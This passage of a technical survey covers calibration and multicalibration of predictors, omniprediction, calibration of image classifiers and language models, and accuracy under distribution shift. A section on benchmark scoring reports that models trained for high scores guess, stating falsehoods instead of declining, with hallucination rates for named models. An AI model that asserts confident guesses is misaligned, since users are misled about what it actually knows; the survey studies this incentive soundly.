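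With k = 98 and α = 0.01, at most 10,000 sizes are unlucky, so a size chosen at random from the first million has at most a 1% chance of being unlucky. Even at the other sizes, the theorem only limits β to 0.1. This gives no useful guarantee for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, since its predictions could be wrong by 0.1/0.1 = 1. Keeping that group's average error to one percentage point requires a β of at most 0.001. That requires a loss almost exactly at the minimum and an α of one millionth, which allows up to 100 million unlucky sizes.

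A developer can avoid the unlucky sizes by minimising the loss plus a penalty of α/(k + 2) for every node. The nodes added by a correction raise the penalty by at most α, so a correction that lowered the loss by more than α would also lower the total. The network that minimises the total therefore already includes any such correction.

Błasiok and colleagues could not show that neural networks have so many unlucky sizes, but they found a simpler family of models that has that many. Suppose the outcome is the majority vote of 99 random yes-or-no inputs, and a model can use at most 90 of them. The majority vote of nine unused inputs then has a correlation of more than 0.095 with the model's errors, however well the developer trains the model.

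The argument also fails when correcting a model takes it outside its original class. A logistic regression with a patch added is generally no longer a logistic regression, and the logistic regression with the lowest loss may not be calibrated even over the whole population.

Unlike Liu and colleagues' theorem, this one compares a network only with others of the same size, so it can apply to a network that is far from the best possible predictor. However, it assumes that training finds nearly the lowest true loss for that size, which in general would take unlimited data and computing. No one has proved that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, achieves this. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the theorem may be relevant to large language models, because these typically see each training example only once, so they have little chance to memorise it. Seeing each example once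 addresses overfitting, but training could still stop well above the minimum loss.

The theorem covers only groups that a small network can identify from the features, and it does not show how to choose k. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free". Their more modest conclusion is that if someone finds a group with miscalibrated predictions, even a team that cares only about loss has a reason to correct them, because doing so lowers the loss.

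### What ordinary training produces in practice

In 2023 Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) then ran 40,000 experiments for *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, using ten kinds of model and eight datasets of tables, images and text. The models ranged from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and a typical group was people over 40 with a college education. Patching needs its own examples, so Hansen and colleagues also trained the ordinary models on the examples that the patched models had to set aside.

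Models that were well calibrated overall without any adjustment tended to be fairly well calibrated on the groups too. Patching could help models that started out poorly calibrated, but traditional calibration methods, which ignore groups, sometimes worked as well. One of these is isotonic regression, which adjusts all predictions with a single rising curve. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) note in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that it gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for patching on some of the benchmarks.

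These results show a correlation across models between two kinds of calibration. They are consistent with Błasiok and colleagues' theorem but don't test it directly, because nobody knows how close the models were to the lowest loss possible for their size. The largest language models in the study are also tiny by 2026 standards.

Patching may have done poorly partly because of the bands. Wide bands hide errors, while narrow ones contain too few examples for a reliable correction. The algorithm also sorts people into bands again at every step. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse a method, first proposed by Tax and colleagues, that relies on ordinary loss minimisation instead. The developer trains a model, gives its prediction to the next model as an extra feature, and repeats this until the loss stops falling appreciably. The developer sorts predictions into bands only once, at the end.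 The result is multicalibrated if each new model is flexible enough to correct a group's predictions within one band without changing the others. The method does not necessarily save data, since more flexible models need more examples.

### One predictor for losses chosen later

Multicalibration also helps when people want to use the same predictions for different decisions. Training usually fixes one loss in advance, but a hospital and an employer may attach different costs to the same mistake, and some costs become known only later. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, call a predictor f an omnipredictor if it can serve a whole family of losses. For every loss ℓ in the family there must be an adjustment k, which uses nothing but the prediction, such that

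E[ℓ(y, k(f))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c)] + δ

for every rule c in a given class of rivals. The rival may be the best rule in the class for that particular loss. The adjustment is simple: treat f as the true probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 people these probabilities of having an infectious disease:

| Predicted probability | People | Infected |
|---|---|---|
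| 5% | 600 | 30 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 |

A nursing home decides who may come to work. Its loss is 9 for admitting an infected person and 1 for turning away a healthy one. If p is the probability that a person is infected, it turns the person away when 9p is more than 1 − p, which means p is above 10%. A health office decides who may go for a walk. Its loss is 1 for letting an infected person out and 3 for keeping a healthy one indoors, so it keeps people in when p is above 75%. The nursing home turns away 400 people, 220 of them healthy, and admits 30 infected people, for a total loss of 30 × 9 + 220 = 490. The health office keeps 100 people in, 10 of them healthy, and lets out 120 infected people, for a total loss of 120 + 10 × 3 = 150.

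A yes-or-no classifier trained for either the nursing home or the office would serve the other badly. The nursing home's classifier would flag 400 people, of whom 45% are infected. This is below the office's threshold, so the office could do no better with that classifier than let everyone out, for a loss of 210. With the office's classifier, the nursing home would have to turn everyone away, for a loss of 790.

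Overall calibration does not guarantee that these decisions are good. Suppose half of the 300 people in the middle row are vaccinated, and that 4% of the vaccinated and 56% of the unvaccinated are infected. The prediction of 30% is right on average, but admitting the vaccinated people would reduce the nursing home's loss on them by 90, from 144 for turning away the healthy ones to 54 for admitting the six infected ones. Multicalibration on vaccination status prevents this by requiring the predictor to give the two halves different probabilities.

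The general proof applies this idea to everyone with the same prediction p. It requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss of an average of several actions is never more than the average of their losses. The loss must also be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the action changes the loss by at most B times as much.

- Take any rival rule. Replace its actions for infected people with their average, and do the same for healthy people. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the rival's loss.
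- Multicalibration makes the rival's actions almost uncorrelated with the outcome among people with the same prediction. The two averages are therefore nearly equal, and the Lipschitz condition means that replacing both with a single action costs little.
- A share p of these people are infected, so the best single action is the one that the adjustment chooses.

If α is the largest average covariance between a rival's actions and the outcome within these sets of people, the rival's average loss can be lower by at most 2αB. B is 9 for the nursing home, so an α of 0.001 limits its extra loss to 18 per 1,000 people. An α of 0.01 would allow 180, which is large compared with its total loss of 490.

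Omniprediction can fail if the loss is not convex or if the competing rules are more complicated than the functions used to test multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three random bits, in which the outcome is 1 if an even number of the bits are 1. No single bit helps predict the outcome, so a prediction of 50% for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums of the bits. Any decision based on that prediction is wrong half the time. But the rule "predict 1 if at least two bits are 1", which applies a threshold to such a sum, is wrong only a quarter of the time.

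Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) find a way around this in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*. Imagine a simulated world with the same people, in which a random draw with the predictor's own probability determines each person's outcome. In that world the predictor is the best possible one, so no rival can beat decisions based on it. If the rival's extra loss,

ℓ(y, c) − ℓ(y, k(f)),

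has nearly the same average in the real and simulated worlds, no rival can win by much in the real world either. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if a given set of tests cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones, and multicalibration is a special case.

This approach lets a developer match the tests to the losses. For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, overall calibration and multiaccuracy are enough. Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration because it requires each test function to be uncorrelated with the errors over the whole population, but not within each band. Non-convex losses need more detailed tests, such as whether a rival's output falls in a certain narrow range. In the three-bit example, testing whether exactly two bits are 1 would show that the 50% prediction is wrong, since the outcome is always 1 in those cases.

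Even so, an omnipredictor is guaranteed to match only the models in its comparison class, all of which may be poor. The loss must also be a sum of individual losses, one per person, which excludes losses that depend on the total number of people treated. The guarantee does not cover decisions that must satisfy a fairness constraint such as equal false positive rates. These need a further adjustment, and *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient one that works for intersecting groups.

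### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing multicalibration error to ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. If the number of groups is fixed, about 1/ε² examples are enough. More complicated forecasts need more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that it takes about 1/ε⁴ examples for properties with two levels and about 1/ε⁵ for one property with three.

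The first algorithms that needed only 1/ε³ examples had to check the groups one by one, which is impossible for very large collections. Practical algorithms instead use a standard training routine to search for a miscalibrated group, and until recently they needed 1/ε⁷ examples or more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reduces this to about d/ε³, where d measures how rich the collection of groups is. A developer who wants only omniprediction can achieve it with about 1/ε² examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the losses and rivals.

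Okoroafor also studied how a regulator could check a predictor that someone else had trained. For some collections of groups, an efficient algorithm can train a multicalibrated predictor, but even approximating a predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. The regulator could efficiently check a stricter version, swap multicalibration, in which the test function can differ for each predicted value.

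## Calibration in image classifiers and language models

Developers train most image classifiers and language models on cross-entropy, which is a proper loss. Some of these models are well calibrated, but others are badly overconfident. Training on a proper loss therefore doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole population, even though that is a much weaker requirement than multicalibration.

### Image classifiers in 2017 and 2021

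An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and its confidence is the highest of these. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that the leading image classifiers of the time were much too confident, although smaller networks a decade earlier had been well calibrated. They measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted a network's predictions into 15 bands by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of predictions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in one band, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other 400 fall in another, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

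CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures with 100 possible labels. LeNet is a design from 1998, and the other networks in this table date from 2015 or later:

| Network | Images | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |

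Guo and colleagues also trained networks that differed in one respect at a time. Adding layers or making them wider tended to reduce the number of wrong labels but increased the calibration error. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers had been using less and less, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was highest.

The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a simple repair that divides the network's raw score for each label by one number, T, before the network's final step. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images. With two labels, a T of 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. Scaling by a single number removed most of the error, so most of it was general overconfidence.

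By 2021, some of the most accurate image models were also among the best calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families, and two new designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best on both measures. Within most families, however, the larger and more accurate models still had slightly higher calibration error. Training one kind of model for longer also made it more accurate and worse calibrated. As in the earlier example of the two laboratories, a correlation across models hides an effect in the other direction.

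Accuracy and calibration both got worse on blurred, pixelated or otherwise altered images, but calibration usually worsened less in larger models. Across several sets of unfamiliar images, the more accurate models were also better calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues warn that measured calibration error can be misleading. Dividing predictions into more bands leaves fewer in each, and chance differences then inflate the measured error, especially for less accurate models. In one family of models, the correlation between calibration error and the share of wrong predictions was positive or negative depending on the number of bands.

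They also asked which model to prefer when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. In their example, the user can set aside a low-confidence prediction at a fixed cost, for instance by sending a scan to a doctor. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other's calibration error was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model cost less to use even when the user set aside up to 70% of cases.

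### When no simple adjustment lowers the loss

A predictor that minimizes a proper loss over all possible predictors is calibrated, but no real network reaches that minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a much weaker condition that is enough for calibration.

Suppose an event happens in only 60% of the cases where a model gives it a probability of 70%. Replacing 70% with 60% in those cases would lower their average squared loss by 0.1² = 0.01. If the event happened in 70% of them, no replacement would help, because a proper loss is lowest on average at the true rate. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs lowers its expected loss. A perfectly calibrated model can still be far from the best possible predictor. The forecaster who gives a 30% chance of snow every morning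 is perfectly calibrated, since no single replacement for 30% would do better.

Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version. They allow only gradual adjustments, which change a prediction f to f + η(f), where η never changes faster than f itself. For squared loss and an outcome y of 1 or 0, they define

post-processing gap = E[(y − f)²] − min E[(y − f − η(f))²]
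smooth calibration error = max E[(y − f) × η(f)],

where the minimum and maximum are over all such η. The post-processing gap is the most that a gradual adjustment can lower the loss. The smooth calibration error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. They prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof is short. Expanding the square shows that an adjustment lowers the loss by

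2 E[(y − f) × η(f)] − E[η(f)²].

The right-hand inequality holds because the first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second can only reduce the total. For the left-hand inequality, let β be the maximum and let η attain it. If we adjust the predictions by βη instead of η, the loss falls by at least β², by the same calculation that limits the number of patches in multicalibration.

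If no gradual adjustment can lower a model's loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. If a gradual adjustment lowers the loss by 0.04, the error is at least 0.02. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustments apply to the log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), which a network computes just before its final step.

The restriction to gradual adjustments avoids a defect in the ordinary calibration error. Suppose half of a population has the outcome and a model gives everyone 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead gives 49.9% to everyone who has the outcome and 50.1% to everyone who does not, the ordinary calibration error, computed without bands, jumps from 0 to about 0.5, although each prediction moved by only 0.001. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0005. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly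 Calibrated*, explain that the smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the least that the predictions might have to move, on average, to become calibrated.

Predictions with a low smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. In the same example, someone who acts whenever the predicted probability is above 50% is wrong every time, even though the opposite rule would always be right. Gopalan and colleagues show that this can happen however small the error is. A known remedy is to add a little random noise to the predictions before acting on them. In the example, this makes the decisions right about half the time, as they would be with the original 50% prediction.

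### Why logistic regression can fail

The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular programming library, described logistic regression as well calibrated because it minimises log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature, x. Half the cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when it is between −1 and 1, and 100% when it is above 1.

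Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve. By symmetry, the best one passes through 50% at x = 0, and minimising the log loss gives a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)):

| x | Fitted probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 83% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |

The fitted probabilities are wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and unlimited data would not reduce this error. A flat curve at 50% is also a logistic regression and is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve. Minimising the loss therefore favours the miscalibrated curve. Replacing every probability between 19% and 81% with 50% and rounding the rest to 0 or 1 could reduce the loss to 0.35, but the result would no longer be a logistic regression, so fitting one cannot produce it.

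Other kinds of model can also make such adjustments. A decision tree sorts cases into final groups and gives each group a probability, so adjusting its outputs only requires changing those probabilities. A neural network can make a gradual adjustment with a few extra layers. If a simple adjustment would noticeably lower the loss of a leading network, its developers would probably have found it already by adding layers or training for longer. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this, as they do for multicalibration, for a developer who adds a penalty for complexity to the squared loss. If the penalty is λ per unit of complexity and an adjustment adds at most one unit, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Again, they do not prove that ordinary training behaves this way.

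### Training loss and test loss

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but calibration depends on the loss on fresh data. On small datasets, the two losses can move in opposite directions. The networks of 2017 could therefore be poorly calibrated, even though this argument seems to imply that deep, thoroughly trained networks should be calibrated.

Suppose a network that chooses between two labels has memorised its training images, so it labels all of them correctly, but it labels only 80% of new images correctly. If further training raises its confidence in every answer from 80% to 99%, the log loss on the training images falls from 0.22 to 0.01. On new images it rises from 0.50 to 0.93, because log loss penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Accuracy on new images stays at 80%, so a developer who checks only accuracy will not notice that the network has become overconfident.

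Guo and colleagues observed something similar on CIFAR-100, with 45,000 training images. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, the share of wrong labels on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss got worse, so continued training improved the labels but made the probabilities less accurate. This also explains why temperature scaling worked so well, since it chooses the temperature T that minimizes log loss on held-out images.

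Błasiok and colleagues suggest that later models were better calibrated because their training sets were so large that lowering the training loss was almost the same as lowering the test loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point to what developers monitor. Language model developers watch the test loss and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the number of wrong labels and often keep training after the test loss starts to rise.

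Some evidence contradicts the dataset-size explanation. Minderer and colleagues compared models first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More images made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the calibration errors of one design were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect that a network's design matters more. These results may not rule out the dataset-size explanation, because all the models finished their training on the same ImageNet pictures, where they could still overfit.

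### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities are usually well calibrated. They are enough for a multiple-choice question, where one token is the whole answer, but less useful for an open question, where the probability of one answer is split among different strings with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

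Nakkiran and colleagues, a team at Apple, measured confidence in the meaning instead:

1. They gave the model a question, preceded by five example questions with answers, and drew 50 answers at random according to the model's own probabilities.
2. They grouped answers with the same meaning. For most tasks, another language model extracted a short answer from each response and judged which ones matched. For many of the mathematics answers, simple text matching was enough.
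3. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%.
4. They repeated this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and checked whether answers with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time.

They ran over 650 such experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning.

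Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. This is surprising because no one had trained them to assign the right probabilities to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with the same idea of simple adjustments. Suppose that, on a certain class of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on phrasings of its leading answer, such as Paris, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the combined probability of those phrasings to 60% would reduce the log loss by about 0.02 per question. If that adjustment was easy to learn, training should already have made it.

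Whether this adjustment is easy depends on the question. A language model produces one token at a time, so it has to predict, before the first word, how likely it is to end up with an answer that means Paris. It only needs to predict its own answer, not the correct one. A model can plausibly do this for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation, where the answer depends on working it has yet to produce.

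Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration on meanings is equivalent to having no loss-reducing adjustment of this kind. They only partly prove that training finds all the easy adjustments and that these adjustments are easy whenever a model can predict its own answers. They therefore tested the idea by adding a small set of trainable weights to five base models and training those weights to predict each model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. Across the five models and three answer styles, calibration was better where the prediction was more accurate. Calibration was good except in the step-by-step answers and the full-sentence answers of the smallest model.

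The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for questions about common misconceptions, where people may write the false answer more often than the true one.

Among the base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. In the overconfident settings, accuracy limited how large the calibration error could be. For example, a model that is always 100% confident and right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 20 points, the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy. Apart from this limit, accuracy and calibration error had little relation. However, earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Other measures correlate with accuracy across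 models for separate reasons.

Base models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, because they became underconfident. Confidence here is the share of reasoning chains that reach the most common answer. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter across different mistakes, the confidence is 60%, but the right answer still wins the vote. If this happens on nearly every problem, the model's accuracy is close to 100% and its calibration error is about 40 points. The problem comes partly from the measure, which compares the winning answer's share of the chains with the accuracy of the vote, although a vote is more reliable than a single chain.

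### Rewards and preference training

Companies usually post-train a base model before offering it to the public, by training it further on instructions, preferences or rewards. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

A simple reward shows why. Suppose two answers to a question are possible, and the evidence available to the model makes the first one right with probability 0.7. The model gives the first answer with probability q, and training rewards it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

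expected reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is highest when q = 1, so training favours a model that always gives the first answer. Measured with 50 samples, that model has 100% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Maximising this reward is the same as minimising absolute loss, which leads to overconfident forecasts, as in the forecasting example near the start. Cross-entropy would lead the model to q = 0.7. A developer could design a proper reward, for example by asking the model to state a probability and subtracting its squared error, but a reward need not be proper.

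A comparison of three related models with seven billion parameters supports this explanation. The first was a Mistral base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers with cross-entropy. The third had both supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Because the models share an origin, this comparison isolates the effect of preference training better than a comparison of unrelated models would, but it covers only one family.

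*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the broader claim that both instruction tuning and training on human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The Mistral comparison suggests that the loss matters more than further training itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also distinguish the confidence in a model's probabilities from the confidence it expresses in words, such as "I am 80% sure". A model can be well calibrated in one and poorly in the other, and users normally see only the words. Some studies have found that instruction-tuned models are better calibrated in words than in probabilities.

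Few recent calibration figures exist for the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. In its earlier report on GPT-4, OpenAI described how training on human feedback affected calibration.

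### Scoring that rewards guessing

Calibration does not stop a language model from making false statements. A base model with no information about someone's birthday might assign the same probability to each of 365 dates. Those probabilities would be calibrated, but any date it produced would almost certainly be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues more generally that models that predict text well can be expected to produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

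A post-trained model could decline to answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, and declining scores 0. Developers who select and train models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

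Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They think adding separate tests for false statements would not be enough while the main scores still reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining to answer scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is one point, and above 75% if it is three. A model can follow such a rule well only if its confidence is reasonably calibrated.

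Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and looks at the ones each model fails to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models had much lower rates in October, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate even though it answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

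This rate differs from calibration error, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 incorrectly and declines 16. Its guessing rate is 24/40, or 60%. If it gives every answer a confidence of 71%, it is almost perfectly calibrated, because 60 of its 84 answers are right. Another model also answers 60 correctly, but it answers only four incorrectly and declines 36, so its guessing rate is 4/40, or 10%. If it also gives every answer a confidence of 71%, its calibration error is 23 points, because 94% of its answers are right.

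The rate can also rise when a model learns more. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a rate of 25%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate doubles to 50%, even though it still gives only 10 wrong answers.

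## Image classifiers on data from new places and sources

Image classifiers that are more accurate on test data from the same source as their training data are usually more accurate on data from other sources too, often so regularly that one accuracy predicts the other. But high accuracy on the familiar data does not guarantee high accuracy elsewhere. The pattern also fails on some datasets, and even where it holds overall, the better models can do worse on large sets of images.

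### A straight line across thousands of models

Theory gives little reason to expect such regularity. The standard bounds guarantee only that a model's accuracies on two sources differ by no more than some measure of the distance between the sources. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 80% accuracy on the first source could have anywhere from 60% to 100% accuracy on the second.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to deep networks. For each pair of image sources, they trained many models on the first, measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On most pairs the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern that researchers now call accuracy on the line.

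| Training images | New test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures with ten labels | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
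| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. For the satellite images, the new accuracy is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate.

The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale can hold only over a limited range. The probit scale has no upper limit, and the fits on it were much more precise.

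The models nearly always did worse on the new images, even when their accuracies on familiar and new images fell along a straight line. On a line with a slope of 0.7 through the 50% point, for example, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar images has 91.9% on new ones, and a model with 84.1% has 75.8%. The first model is still more accurate, but its error rate is more than three times as high on the new images. People do about equally well on the original and re-created CIFAR-10 test sets, so the drop there reflects a weakness of the models.

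Changing a single design also moves models along the same line. Miller and colleagues found this when they stopped training at different points, used between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and varied the size of the networks. This is evidence of a causal effect, not only a correlation across finished models. Calibration, however, got worse with longer training in the image models that Minderer and colleagues studied.

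Where accuracies follow the line, a developer can choose a model for new data by comparing accuracies on the old data. The line also gives a baseline for methods that are supposed to make models robust. Anything that raises ordinary accuracy moves a model up the line, so a method adds robustness beyond that only if it puts the model above the line. But a model above the line is not necessarily useful. Suppose a developer takes the model with accuracies of 97.7% on familiar images and 91.9% on new ones in a two-label task, and replaces half its answers with coin flips. The accuracies fall to 73.9% and 71.0%. The line predicts only 67.3% on new images for a model with 73.9% on familiar ones, so the altered model is above the line even though it is much less accurate on both.

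### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain how such a line could arise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features x equal yμ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each feature. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts +1 when the weighted sum θ·x is positive.

1. The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, where |θ| is the length of the weight vector. On the probit scale, the classifier's accuracy is therefore z = θ·μ / (σ|θ|).
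2. On the new source, the mean is αμ + βΔ and the noise has standard deviation γσ. The number α strengthens or weakens the old signal, γ changes the noise, and Δ is a random direction of length one.
3. Substituting these into the formula for z gives the new accuracy on the probit scale:

z′ = (α/γ) × z + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / |θ|).

4. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and a random direction. In d dimensions it is typically around 1/√d, which is 0.003 for 100,000 features. The second term is then negligible, and every linear classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ.

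The slope of 0.7 in the example above corresponds to α = 0.7 and γ = 1, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are not linear, fell on the same line in that simulation.

The derivation relies on two assumptions that help explain the exceptions. One is that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights. An adversary who knows the weights can choose Δ to point against them, and the linear relationship then breaks down. Pretraining on other data can make the model do better than the line predicts, if those data contain information about the shift.

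The other assumption is that the noise in every feature changes by the same factor. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature with a mean of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another relies on a feature with a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are 97.7% accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 92.1% and the second's to 57.9%. If the added noise is instead proportional to each feature's original standard deviation, both classifiers lose the same amount of accuracy.

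Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. The model is far simpler than real photographs, but it correctly predicted which of these two shifts would preserve the line.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The most serious exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments is Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. Models learn to detect tumour tissue and are then tested on images from a hospital that isn't in the training set. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Ordinary accuracy would therefore give a new hospital almost no help in choosing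 among these models.

Random differences between training runs contribute to the spread, but it remained large when the researchers averaged each model over ten runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it. Another possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many variants of a few pictures, and accuracy on the new source became much more variable.

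### How label errors can reverse the line

On Camelyon17, accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between the two can become negative when models memorise wrong labels.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details that happen to distinguish that example, because the relevant features point to the right label. The effects of these details mostly cancel out on new data from the same source and do little harm, but the details may all shift together on data from a new source.

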